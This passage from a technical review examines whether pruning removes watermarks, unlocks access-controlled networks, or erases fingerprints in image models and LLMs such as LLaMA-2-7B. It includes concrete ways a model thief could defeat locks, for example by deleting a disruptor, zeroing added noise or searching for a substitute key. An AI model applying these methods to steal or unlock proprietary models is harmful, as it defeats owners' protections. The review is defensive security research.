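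Liebenwein and colleagues give some reason to think that careful pruning preserves more than ordinary accuracy. They identified the 10% of pixels in each image that mattered most to a network's classification. Pruned versions of the network could also classify the images confidently from those pixels alone, but a separately trained network could not. The pruned versions also agreed with the original network on noisy images more often than the separate network did, though less so at higher sparsity. These tests did not include secret triggers with unrelated labels, which the network may handle differently.

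A pruned model can perform well overall and still lose a particular behaviour. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares a model that lost the smallest 30% of its neurons with one that lost a random 30% of its attention heads. The first had the better perplexity, 74.61 against 140.10. But on a task that requires choosing between two names, it favoured the wrong name by 2.475, compared with 0.706 for the other model. Pruning could in principle also break a watermark while leaving perplexity acceptable.

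### Pruning as a game

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, modelled the attacker's decision mathematically. The owner first embeds a watermark, and the attacker then chooses *k*, the fraction of neurons to remove, without knowing the trigger. The model assumes that watermark success falls exponentially with *k*, from its initial value *W*₀ to

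*W*(*k*) = *W*₀ exp(−*ak*),

apart from a constant remainder. Accuracy falls in a straight line, by α*k*, and the work of pruning costs *ck*. If β is the importance that the attacker attaches to destroying the watermark, and *b* = β*W*₀, the attacker wants to maximise

*U*(*k*) = constant − *b* exp(−*ak*) − (α + *c*)*k*.

Removing slightly more neurons brings a gain of *ba* exp(−*ak*) per unit of *k* and costs α + *c*. The attacker should continue until the two are equal, which gives

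*k** = (1/*a*) ln(*ba*/(α + *c*)).

If *ba* is no greater than α + *c*, even the first cut harms the attacker at least as much as it helps, so the attacker should not prune.

Suppose *b* = 0.9 and α + *c* = 2. To compare the optimum with the two points, suppose also that β = 1, pruning's only drawback is lost accuracy, and the owner's threshold is 15%. Each 1% of neurons removed then lowers accuracy by two percentage points, so a five-point limit on accuracy loss puts the accuracy point at 2.5%.

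| *a* | Optimal pruning *k** | Watermark success at *k** | Accuracy lost at *k** | Verification point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.2% | 1% | 4.5 points | 0.9% |
| 20 | 11% | 10% | 22 points | 9% |
| 2 | none | 90% | none | 90% |

Only the watermark with *a* = 200 can be removed within the budget. With *a* = 20, the formula leads to an attack that defeats verification but ruins the model for most purposes. Under the formula, any loss of accuracy is acceptable if the watermark weakens enough, but a thief with a fixed budget can't accept a loss above it.

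### Checking the model on ResNet-18

Huang and colleagues tested the model on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They added a 5×5-pixel patch to 1% of the training images and gave those images one fixed label. The network had an accuracy of 79.47%, which is low for this architecture, and a watermark success rate of 90.39%. They then estimated which neurons the watermark depended on and removed between 0.5% and 5% of them.

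With 5% of neurons deleted, accuracy was 78.85% and watermark success was 85.04%. Across five random seeds, the fitted value of *a* was about 1.25, and the exponential curve explained more than 96% of the variation. The fit is weak support for exponential decay, because a straight line through the same endpoints would differ from the curve by less than 0.05 percentage points over the tested range. If extended to the deletion of every neuron, the curve implies a watermark success rate of 26%.

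Experiments at higher sparsities suggest that backdoors and accuracy both decline slowly at first and then sharply. The backdoors in the Fine-Pruning experiments survived a lot of pruning before they collapsed, whereas an exponential curve falls fastest at the start. With Li, Tondi and Barni's own watermark, the error did not grow in a straight line. It rose by less than one point over the first 30% of sparsity, but by almost seven points between 50% and 60%.

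The predicted optimum is also hard to check. Huang and colleagues report a theoretical *k** of 2.07% and a measured optimum of 2.00%, but not the values of *c* and β they used. With *a* = 1.25, a *k** of 2.07% requires *ba* to be only 2.6% larger than α + *c*. If it were 10% larger, *k** would be 7.6%, and if the two were equal, *k** would be zero. A small change in an unreported value could therefore produce or remove the agreement. For separate layers, prediction and measurement are much further apart, with a predicted optimum of 50% and a best measured value of 3% in six cases.

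At the reported optimum, watermark success falls by only about two points. An owner could still easily recognise the model, so the attack that is optimal under the formula does not remove the watermark.

The paper's conclusions about sparse watermarks conflict with its equations. Huang and colleagues write in the abstract that sparse watermarking can resist removal, and in the conclusion that sparser watermarks are more robust. In their model, however, *a* = γη/ρ, where ρ is the fraction of neurons that carry the watermark, γ is the share of trigger images in the training data, and η measures how effectively the attacker finds the right neurons. A smaller ρ makes *a* larger and the watermark easier to remove, so they advise owners to increase ρ. Their experiment does not vary ρ, so it cannot show which claim is right.

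The weak resistance of GreedyMark, the concentrated white-box mark that Yao and colleagues tested, supports the equations on this point. The role of γ is more doubtful, because under the formula, training on more trigger images makes the watermark decay faster, although such training should normally increase the margins that protect it.

The abstract also describes an exponential lower bound on watermark detection after an attack, but the formula in the paper is an upper bound. It gives a maximum for the detection success rate, while an owner needs a guaranteed minimum. The derivation of *k** then uses the upper bound as if it were the actual success rate.

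*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) shows how an owner could guarantee that pruning below a certain sparsity won't change a given answer. It multiplies the size of the weight change by a limit on how much such a change can affect the outputs, then compares the result with the answer's margin. For one image in a ResNet-18, the calculation ruled out a change below 11% sparsity, and the answer actually changed at 17%. The guarantee depends on an estimate of that limit. It also covers only one image, so an owner would need to repeat the calculation for enough of the trigger set to stay above the decision threshold.

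## Does pruning open a locked model?

Untargeted pruning is unlikely to open a locked model. In the clearest test, accuracy without the key stayed low at every sparsity, and heavier pruning also made the key stop working. Locks added to a finished network are the likely exceptions, because their published designs imply that deleting the right component would restore most or all of the network's accuracy.

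### Three possible outcomes

A thief only has to break something in a watermarked model, but has to make a locked one better at its task, and deleting weights seldom does that. A pruned lock can end up in one of three states:

| Outcome | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy without the key | Who can use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lock survives | High | Low | Key holders |
| The key stops working | Low | Low | Nobody |
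| The lock opens | High or low | High | Everybody |

Someone without the key can measure a pruned model's accuracy only without it, so they can't tell whether the lock survived or the key stopped working. An experiment has to report accuracy both with and without the key to show which happened. Locks that open when the model is pruned to a chosen sparsity are a separate case, because pruning is the key.

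The attacker may also be a customer with a valid key. In *IDEA*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2024) give each customer a copy of the model that responds to a different key. If a copy turns up on somebody's website, the owner sends it images carrying each recorded key. The key that produces good answers identifies the customer who leaked the copy.

The lock therefore also works as a watermark against a dishonest customer. The response that identifies the customer is the same one that makes the model useful, so pruning cannot destroy that response and leave a working model unless it also opens the lock.

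### Locks learned in training

Many locks, including M-LOCK, use the Authority Backdoor's training method, which gives correct labels to images that contain the key and wrong labels to images that lack it. ModelLock uses an image style as the key (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*). For example, the owner might train the network on pictures converted to look like oil paintings, and users would then have to convert new pictures in the same way.

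For the Authority Backdoor, Yang and colleagues minimise

Σ L(*f*(image with key), true label) + λ Σ L(*f*(plain image), random wrong label),

where *f* is the network, L is the loss and λ sets how much the plain images count.

SSAT, a lock that Xu and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, trains the network to label every plain image of class *y* as class *y* + 1. Anyone who notices this shift can reverse it to recover the correct labels, even though SSAT's unauthorised accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.60%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

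Random wrong labels may leak information too. With ten classes, the ideal answer to a plain image under the formula above assigns a probability of one ninth to each wrong class and zero to the true class, so the class with the lowest score would be the right one. The Authority Backdoor's unauthorised accuracy is below chance, so the network has apparently learned to avoid the true class to some extent. Low unauthorised accuracy alone therefore does not prove that a lock is secure.

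Xu and colleagues try to make the answers to plain images uninformative. They hide a binary key in each image by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. The key has 256 bits for small images and 1,024 bits for larger ones. They then train three networks. One classifies images with the right key. The other two give nearly random answers, one to plain images and one to images with a wrong key.

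Finally, they train a single network to imitate all three, in several hidden layers as well as in the output. In many earlier locks, they argue, only the last layers treat keyed and plain images differently, so the early layers still compute useful features for a thief. A locked ResNet-18 gave these accuracies:

| Dataset | Unprotected network | Locked, right key | Locked, no key | Locked, wrong key |
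|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.58% | 93.15% | 10.13% | 9.69% |
| Caltech-101, 101 types of object | 75.73% | 77.23% | 1.04% | 1.38% |
| GTSRB, 43 traffic signs | 97.29% | 97.78% | 2.01% | 3.33% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 88.85% | 89.31% | 10.35% | 10.08% |

### Pruning a trained lock

Xu and colleagues applied magnitude pruning to the whole network at sparsities from 5% to 95%. Below 30%, accuracy changed little with or without the key. At higher sparsities, accuracy with the key fell sharply and accuracy without it stayed low, so pruning did not open the lock at any sparsity.

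They also removed filters from the last convolutional layer, starting with the smallest. Accuracy without the key stayed below 20% on every dataset, however many filters they removed. For the traffic signs, 20% would be almost nine times the accuracy of random guessing, but still too low for the model to be of much use.

This is expected because pruning does not target the lock, and setting small weights to zero does not teach a network the right labels for plain images. At very high sparsity, a classifier often assigns most images to the same class, so its accuracy is close to chance.

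A limit of 30% is low for a ResNet-18. AprilPyone and Kiya's watermarked ResNet-18 kept its accuracy until about 60% sparsity. The locked network may be more fragile because it depends on a very faint signal. On the datasets with small images, changing one bit of the key severely reduced accuracy, and changing three bits reduced it to 21% or less. Pruning errors in the early layers could have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues did not report how an unprotected ResNet-18 responds to the same pruning, so some of the loss may be unrelated to the lock.

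If the lock is the cause, honest customers also could not prune the model much to fit it on a small device. They would have to ask the owner for a smaller locked version.

A more determined thief could prune in ways these tests do not cover. Removing filters from the last layer cannot restore features that the early layers never computed. Both tests also based removal on size, but a thief with some labelled images can measure directly whether a deletion helps.

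A thief could fit a mask to every neuron, as Wu and Wang did to remove backdoors, but choose the masks that maximise accuracy on plain images. The thief would then delete the neurons with the lowest mask values. This would probably work best on a lock whose early layers compute the same features with and without the key. Xu and colleagues built a version of their lock like this by imitating only the outputs of the three networks. Fine-tuning restored more of this version's accuracy than the full version's, but they report pruning results only for the full version.

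### Searching for a key

Yang and colleagues tested the Authority Backdoor against fine-tuning and several ways of recovering the trigger, but not against pruning. Ten passes of fine-tuning on 100 clean images left unauthorised accuracy below 1% in a variant trained to resist fine-tuning.

Standard methods for recovering triggers did not open the lock either. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that makes the model put all images in one class, but the key to this lock makes the model classify each image correctly. As a result, Neural Cleanse raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to only 31.10%.

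Yang and colleagues therefore changed the goal of the search. They kept Neural Cleanse's pattern and mask, but looked for the combination that best makes the network give every image its true label. An attacker needs labelled images for this search, but not the hardware that produces the real key. The left half of the table below shows the results. The right half shows what happened after Yang and colleagues added a defence called randomised smoothing, which trains the network on images with strong random noise:

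| Network and dataset | Real key | Found key | No key | Smoothed, real key | Smoothed, found key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.13% | 94.26% | 6.02% | 78.48% | 14.18% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 98.55% | 97.62% | 9.40% | 62.75% | 14.24% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 53.03% | 14.10% | 5.76% | 18.52% | 12.86% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 85.20% | 86.15% | 6.50% | 60.88% | 28.10% |
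| Vision transformer, TinyImageNet | 37.64% | 9.42% | 1.25% | 23.53% | 1.07% |

On the easier datasets, the found key worked about as well as the real one. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues report 91.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the found key, which would also mean the lock gave almost no protection. They ran the search on test images, which may have inflated the result, but a small pattern has little capacity to fit particular images.

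Smoothing stops the search, but an authorised user of the ResNet-18 loses almost 16 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, the network keeps only about a third of its accuracy. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, smoothing also raises accuracy without any key from 6.50% to 31.95%.

Smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the most likely class wins with probability at least *p* under noise of standard deviation σ, no change to the input smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This guarantee does not apply to pruning, because pruning changes the weights rather than the input.

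A thief who plans to search for a key has a reason not to prune first. The search relies on the network's response to the key, and pruning may damage that response without making the network more accurate on plain images.

### Detectors and disruptors

A lock can also be a small addition to a network that already works. Sutton and colleagues add such a lock without any training. They give one neuron, the detector, random weights, then compute a small image patch that activates it strongly. Ordinary images do not activate the detector. A second component, the disruptor, spoils the network's answers unless it receives the detector's signal. Users unlock the model by placing the patch in a corner of each image.

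Sutton and colleagues write that pruning the disruptor leaves the model permanently locked. Their own construction suggests otherwise. In the version for convolutional classifiers, the disruptor sits in the last layer, which computes the class scores as *Wh* + *b*. Here *h* holds the layer's inputs, *W* its weights and *b* one bias per class. The lock replaces *b* with a random vector *b*′. It also sets the column of *W* that receives the detector's signal to

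(*b* − *b*′)/γ,

where γ is the strength of the signal when the patch is present. The signal then contributes γ × (*b* − *b*′)/γ, which turns *b*′ back into *b*. Without the patch, the signal is zero and *b*′ remains.

Suppose a picture of a cat gives the scores 5, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and horse before the layer adds the biases. Let *b* be (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), *b*′ be (−4, 3, 6) and γ be 10. The special column is then (0.41, −0.32, −0.59), and the scores are:

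| Change to the locked model | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 5, 7: horse | 5.1, 1.8, 1.1: cat |
| Delete the detector | 1, 5, 7: horse | 1, 5, 7: horse |
| Set *b*′ to zero | 5, 2, 1: cat | 9.1, −1.2, −4.9: cat |

Deleting the detector makes the key stop working, as Sutton and colleagues say, but deleting the disruptor opens the lock in this example. The thief loses only the original biases, which are the same for every image. If these biases are small compared with the differences between the scores, accuracy should hardly change.

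Sutton and colleagues also argue that nobody can recover the original biases without knowing γ, but γ is a single number, and a thief should be able to find a good value by trying a range of them on a few labelled images. The original biases equal *b*′ plus γ times the special column, and the thief can read both *b*′ and that column from the model file.

Their lock for an image generator is even easier to remove. The key is 20 extra input numbers. Without them, one channel becomes active and feeds weights that ruin the picture. The right key sets that channel's output to zero. Deleting the channel does the same, so a thief gets the same output as a key holder.

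The version for vision transformers adds an extra block to the network. The block's last weight matrix is zero except for one row of noise, which spoils the classification unless the key turns it off. Deleting that row has almost the same effect as using the key, and deleting the neuron that feeds it should work too. In the convolutional version, by contrast, deleting the detector stops the key from working.

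The thief has to find these components before pruning them. In their basic form they are easy to spot, because the signal travels through a channel that is almost empty and inactive on ordinary images. Sutton and colleagues accept that practical locks need to be better hidden, and suggest adding small random values and spreading several detectors and disruptors through the network. These measures would make targeted pruning harder, but there is no test of how much harder.

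Magnitude pruning usually leaves biases alone, so the convolutional lock's disruptor would remain. Ordinary images do not activate the lock's detector, so activation-based pruning would remove it early and the key would stop working.

Sutton and colleagues pruned some of their models, removing either single weights or whole units with small weights. The detector's response to its trigger changed relatively little, which suggests that the key would often keep working. But they measured only that response, not the model's accuracy with or without the patch. They also advise scaling down the detector's weights to make it harder to notice, which could make it more likely to be among the first units that magnitude pruning removes.

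### Noise added to a finished network

The access control system that Pei, Liu and Liu (2026) describe in *LymphNode* also leaves the original weights unchanged. A plug-in adds a fixed pattern of noise to some channels inside the network:

spoiled features = original features + (mask × noise).

The mask selects the channels to which the network's error is most sensitive. A user gets access by changing the image slightly so that the first layer's output contains a secret 32-bit code. When the plug-in finds the code, it cancels the noise. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noise in 60% of the channels, accuracy was 94.5% with the code and 13.6% without it. Noise in 20% of the channels was not enough to lock the model, since accuracy without the code was still 88.6%.

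Pei and colleagues argue that pruning cannot remove this protection. Ordinary pruning removes unimportant channels, so it would miss the ones with noise, and removing the important channels would ruin the classifier. They support this with their channel-selection experiment but did not test pruning.

A thief who can edit the model can open this lock. The noise is a separate set of numbers, and setting it to zero leaves every channel in place and fully restores the original network. The argument relies on the mistaken assumption that the thief has to remove the channels along with the noise.

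Pei and colleagues acknowledge that someone with write access to the parameters could bypass the protection. Their main threat model covers attackers who can only query the model and therefore cannot prune it. If an attacker has the file, the lock's protection depends on whatever prevents them from editing it.

### Neuron passwords

In *EdgePro*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use the outputs of certain neurons as the key. The owner picks 5% of the neurons in each layer at random and gives each one a fixed value between 0 and 1. When an authorised user runs the model, the software replaces these neurons' outputs with the fixed values and multiplies each layer's outputs by a secret factor.

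Training alternates between batches with correct labels, run with the fixed values and factors in place, and batches with wrong labels, run without them. Authorised accuracy averaged 1.63 percentage points lower than after normal training, and unauthorised accuracy was about the level of guessing.

Chen and colleagues report that the lock is robust against pruning. They describe the pruning attacker's goal as a model that works normally without the password, so "robust" here means that pruning did not open the lock. This result does not show whether the password still worked in the pruned model.

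The design gives some reason to expect that pruning won't open the lock. The password requires each chosen neuron to output a particular value between 0 and 1, but deleting a neuron fixes its output at zero. Deleting all the chosen neurons is therefore like entering a password of zeros. In a layer of 120 neurons, 5% is six neurons, and the chance that all six of their random values are close to zero (below 0.1) is one in a million. Pruning also wouldn't supply the secret factors.

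The weights leading into the chosen neurons are also of little use to a key holder, because the software overwrites those neurons' outputs. An attacker could delete all of these weights without affecting authorised accuracy. Pruning elsewhere damages authorised answers as it would in any network.

A password different from the original can also unlock the model. Chen and colleagues searched for the password in a LeNet-5 trained on handwritten digits, with the secret factors already known. When the password used only one neuron, the search found a different neuron and value that gave an accuracy of 97.90%. With two neurons, the search took about 46 times as long on average, and with three it could exceed the 48-hour limit. The number of chosen neurons therefore matters more than whether the attacker can identify each one.

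### Altered and encrypted weights

Some locks change the stored weights and give authorised users a way to restore them. Xu and colleagues describe NNSplitter, which alters a few important filters and relies on trusted hardware to run the model correctly. Yang and colleagues compare their own lock with AdvParams, which changes selected weights after training. In their CIFAR-10 tests, AdvParams reached 92.02% accuracy with the key and 10.86% without it.

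Pruning could partly repair a model that was locked by changing its weights. If the lock changes a weight from *w* to *w* + *p*, the weight is wrong by |*p*|. Pruning sets it to zero, which leaves an error of |*w*|, so the weight ends up closer to its original value whenever |*p*| is larger than |*w*|.

In the six-weight example from the start, all inputs equal 1 and the sum is 0.67. If a lock changes the third weight from 0.40 to −2.00, the sum becomes −1.73. Deleting that weight gives 0.27, which is much closer to the original. Magnitude pruning would keep it because it is now the largest of the six, so the thief would have to look for unusually large weights. An owner can counter this by keeping the altered weights within the normal range. Deletion would also only partly repair the network if the lock had altered filters that the network needs.

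Pruning cannot open a lock like Deep-Lock, which encrypts the model's parameters with substitution tables and decrypts them for every query. Pei and colleagues criticise decrypting for every query as too slow for small devices. If a thief sets some of the encrypted parameters to zero, the rest remain encrypted. Decrypting the model with the key would then turn those zeros into other values, which could damage the model instead of pruning it and might make the key useless.

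### Keys in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, Tan, Wong and Chan (2022) use a sequence of vectors as the key. The network processes the key alongside its input and computes a gate at each step *t*:

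*g*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵢ*k*ₜ + *W*ₕ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*).

Here *k*ₜ is the current part of the key, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the hidden state the key has produced so far, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the hidden state of the real input by this gate. With the right key, the gate is close to 1 and information passes through, while a wrong key lowers the gate and disrupts the sequence.

The method, called Gatekeeper, has a private version and a public one. In the private version, users need the key, so it works as a lock. In the public version, training also teaches the network to work without the gate, and only the owner uses the key, to prove ownership. Tan and colleagues tested the public version:

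| Network and task | No key | Right key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, classifying questions | 86.16% | 86.21% | 75.78% |
| BiGRU, classifying questions | 86.05% | 86.79% | 83.76% |
| Translation, English to French | 29.11 | 29.15 | 13.62 |

The translation scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. A user of these models can leave out the key. Even with a wrong key, the BiGRU classifier loses only about three percentage points.

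The pruning experiment tests a watermark. Training gives each number in the key's first hidden state a chosen sign, and the signs encode the owner's message. Tan and colleagues removed the smallest weights across the network and checked how many signs were still correct.

With 60% of the weights pruned, nearly all the signs in the question classifiers were correct, but accuracy had fallen by 10% to 20%. Pruning damaged the translation network far more. Its BLEU score dropped by almost 30% at 20% sparsity and reached zero at 40% sparsity, where about 90% of the signs were still correct.

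In the private version, damage like this would probably make the model translate badly for key holders before it erased the owner's message. It would not help someone without the key, because pruning does not open the gate. The results cannot confirm this, though, because they come from models that were never locked.

None of these tests used a large language model. An owner could lock one with a password in the prompt, much as the Authority Backdoor uses a pattern in an image. A test of whether pruning opens such a lock would have to measure the protected ability with and without the password at each sparsity level. Perplexity would not be enough, because a locked model may write fluent text and still give wrong answers to anyone without the password.

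## Do fingerprints in large language models survive pruning?

Fingerprints that an owner reads from a language model's weights or attention usually survive pruning, even pruning that badly damages the model. Fingerprints that the owner adds by training survive less reliably. Some disappear after fairly light pruning, but in several tests the model's predictions had become much worse by then.

### Triggers, memorised text and built-in features

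Instructional Fingerprinting (IF) trains a model to give a fixed reply to prompts that contain rare words. HashChain uses natural questions instead, and a cryptographic hash assigns each question an unrelated word as its answer. Both are trigger-based, so the owner measures trigger recall, which papers on language models call the fingerprint success rate.

*CTCC* (2025) uses a contradiction between two messages as its trigger. A user might first say that they dislike drinking water, then mention drinking three bottles of it that day. The model responds to the second message with a reply the owner chose. Of the 2,000 training conversations, 500 contained a contradiction and 500 began the same way but stayed consistent, to train the model not to react to the first message alone. Because the trigger is a rule, the owner can write new test conversations if old ones leak.

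Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, do without a special reply. They fine-tune the model on 100 ordinary news texts and later check whether a suspect model has memorised them. A model usually finds a memorised text more probable than close variants of it. For each text *x*, they make ten variants by replacing 30% of the words or word pieces, and in effect compute

*s*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − average log *p*(variant).

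Some texts are more probable than their variants in any model. The method corrects for this by subtracting the value of *s* for a reference model trained on other texts from the same source. If *s* is 15 in the suspect model and 10 in the reference model, the text scores 5. (The paper's formula has the opposite sign, which conflicts with its own rule that high scores indicate memorisation.) The owner needs the suspect model's probabilities, which some public interfaces don't provide.

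SELF and AttnDiff are intrinsic fingerprints. SELF uses the weights that control attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word in a language model draws on earlier ones. AttnDiff uses the resulting attention patterns.

### What pruning costs in perplexity

For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), a model's perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens)).

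On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 48.37 before pruning, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1/48, or 2.1%. At a perplexity of 73, that probability is about 1.4%.

Xu and colleagues pruned the model with LLM-Pruner, a structured pruning tool that can remove parts of a model at random, by the size of their weights (measured by absolute values, L1, or squares, L2), or by a Taylor estimate of the resulting error. At 20% sparsity, perplexity rose to 65.86 with Taylor and 73.46 with random pruning, but to 654.82 with L1, so they tested L1 and L2 at only 5%. Even that roughly doubled perplexity, so the 5% tests were harsher than the 20% ones.

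The table combines their results with those in *CTCC*, which cover random and Taylor pruning at 10% and 20%. The table also includes ProFlingo, an intrinsic method that searches for prompts that make the original model give a chosen wrong answer. All figures except perplexity and AUC are success rates. AUC, the measure used in *Reading Between the Lines*, is the area under the curve across all thresholds.

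| Pruning | Perplexity | IF | HashChain | ProFlingo | CTCC | EverTracer | EverTracer AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.37 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0.99 |
| Taylor, 10% | 53.33 | 50% | 90% | 2% | 100% | – | – |
| Random, 10% | 56.55 | 37.5% | 60% | 32% | 96.84% | – | – |
| Taylor, 20% | 65.86 | 0% | 70% | 2% | 65.26% | 72% | 0.95 |
| Random, 20% | 73.46 | 0% | 30% | 24% | 90.53% | 27% | 0.84 |
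| L2, 5% | 92.51 | 0% | 40% | 12% | – | 16% | 0.74 |
| L1, 5% | 99.25 | 0% | 30% | 4% | – | 13% | 0.74 |

HashChain survives pruning fairly evenly across the copies in the table. It uses only ten questions, so a success rate of 30% means three correct answers. If an unrelated model gave the assigned word to 1% of such questions, it would get three or more right about once in 9,000 tests. The owner could therefore probably identify every pruned copy.

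IF fails completely in four settings. Its success rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests a test set of eight prompts. Xu and colleagues also departed slightly from the original method by embedding IF with LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights instead of changing the weights themselves. They acknowledge that this may make the fingerprint weaker than full fine-tuning would.

CTCC does best at 10% sparsity. At 20%, its success rate falls less under random pruning than under Taylor pruning, although the Taylor-pruned model predicts text better. The reason is unclear. A pruned model might also give the owner's reply to ordinary prompts, as with badly damaged image classifiers. The unpruned model never did so in 5,000 attempts, but a pruned one may behave differently.

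The two papers report identical results for HashChain at 20%, and some of the same researchers worked on both. The results are probably the same measurements, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first.

The 20% results matter to a thief only if the thief will accept that much damage to the model. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) treat a Penn Treebank perplexity of 60 or more as unacceptable, because older recurrent networks do better. By this standard, only the models pruned to 10% are still useful, and IF, HashChain and CTCC all remain at least partly readable in them. The limit is rough, because those older networks usually predicted whole words, while LLaMA predicts word pieces.

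### Why EverTracer's two measures disagree

EverTracer's success rate falls below 30% in three of the four settings, while its AUC never falls below 0.74. The success rate is the share of the 100 fingerprint texts that score above a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set so that at most 5% of unseen texts exceed it. AUC, which here compares texts instead of models, is the probability that a randomly chosen fingerprint text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. A model that has memorised nothing should get about 0.5.

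Pruning can lower the scores of most fingerprint texts below the threshold even if fingerprint texts still score higher, on average, than unseen texts. If both sets of scores follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.74 corresponds to a success rate of about 23%. The measured rates of 13% and 16% are lower, perhaps because a few unseen texts score unusually high and raise the threshold.

AUC is the better basis for an ownership claim here, because the claim concerns the whole set of texts and AUC uses all their scores. With 100 fingerprint texts and 100 unseen ones, chance would produce AUCs around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so 0.74 is nearly six standard deviations above chance. A success rate of 13% is weaker evidence, though well above the 5% expected by chance. The same rate would be stronger evidence for HashChain, where chance matches should be close to zero.

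An AUC above 0.5 shows only that the suspect model treats these texts differently from unseen ones. Xu and colleagues took their texts from AG News and XSum, two public datasets that another developer could have used for training. An owner would need private texts to rule out independent training on the same data. The owner would also need to test many unrelated models, which Xu and colleagues expect to score close to 0.5.

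### Fingerprints in the attention weights

Attention uses two weight matrices per layer, *W*_Q for queries and *W*_K for keys, and only their combined effect matters. A thief could therefore multiply *W*_Q by an invertible matrix *C* and *W*_K by the transposed inverse of *C*. This would make the weights look different without changing the model's answers. SELF avoids the problem by working with the products

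*A* = *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ and *B* = *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K.

The matrix *C* cancels out in *A*. The owner computes the singular values of *A*, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in different directions. These values stay the same if the thief reorders the model's hidden units. Neither change affects the eigenvalues of *B*.

Pruning does change these values, but there is a limit on how far it can move the singular values:

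|σᵢ(*A* + Δ*A*) − σᵢ(*A*)| ≤ ‖Δ*A*‖.

Here σᵢ is the *i*-th singular value, Δ*A* is the change pruning makes to *A*, and ‖Δ*A*‖ is the largest factor by which Δ*A* stretches any vector. If pruning alters *A* only slightly, every singular value stays close to its original value.

SELF keeps the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers, 4,096 numbers in all. It scales each list to unit length and adds up the absolute differences between the two models' values. A total below 24 counts as a match.

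Zhang and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B with SliceGPT, which removes whole rows or columns of the weight matrices while trying to preserve accuracy. The model became useless to a thief before its fingerprint disappeared. At a pruning ratio of 0.25, perplexity had passed their limit of 60, but the fingerprint distance was still below 24.

### Why a change of shape breaks some fingerprints

Some intrinsic fingerprints compare weights position by position. PCS, one of the two HuRef scores in these tests, joins all of each model's weights into one vector and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Structured pruning leaves one vector shorter than the other, so the weights no longer line up. The resulting score of zero does not measure how similar the remaining weights are.

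SELF can still compare such models because it takes 256 values from each matrix, whatever its size. AttnDiff (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as a statement that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect. For each pair, the owner records how the change of word shifts attention in every head and summarises each shift with three singular values. This gives 3,072 numbers per pair for LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, but only 1,152 for a pruned version with 24 layers of 16 heads.

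To compare the two, the owner calculates how similar each prompt pair's numbers are to every other pair's within the same model. With 60 pairs, this produces a 60 × 60 matrix for either model. If *K* and *K*′ are the two matrices after removing average effects, their similarity is

CKA = tr(*KK*′) / √(tr(*KK*) tr(*K*′*K*′)),

where tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A value of 1 means that the prompt pairs relate to one another in the same way in both models, up to an overall scale.

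Both methods were tested on Sheared-LLaMA, a family of smaller models made from LLaMA-2-7B by structured pruning. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) explains how its three versions differ. The first comes directly from pruning, the developers then trained it further on general text, and finally they fine-tuned the result on ShareGPT conversations. The last three rows of the table are models that lost single weights and kept their shape:

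| Model | PCS | SELF distance | AttnDiff similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, pruned only | 0.0000 | 23.25 | 0.9879 |
| 1.3B, trained further | 0.0000 | 16.81 | 0.9938 |
| 1.3B, fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0000 | 16.80 | 0.9903 |
| 2.7B, pruned only | 0.0000 | 11.05 | 0.9929 |
| 2.7B, trained further | 0.0000 | 9.81 | 0.9952 |
| 2.7B, fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0000 | 11.06 | 0.9936 |
| 7B, Sparse-LLaMA | 0.9560 | 2.76 | 0.9996 |
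| 7B, Wanda | 0.9620 | 3.03 | 0.9927 |
| 7B, GBLM | 0.9616 | 3.12 | 0.9995 |

AttnDiff recognises all nine pruned models, each with a similarity of at least 0.9879. SELF also recognises all nine, but only narrowly recognises the smallest model before further training. That training brought the model closer to the original on both measures, and may have restored some of the attention behaviour that pruning disrupted.

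If the smallest half of the weights holds about 7% of the sum of squares, as estimated earlier, removing it gives a cosine of √0.93, or about 0.96, between the original and pruned weights. The PCS scores of the last three models are almost the same, which suggests that these models lost about half of their weights.

### Removing half of the weights

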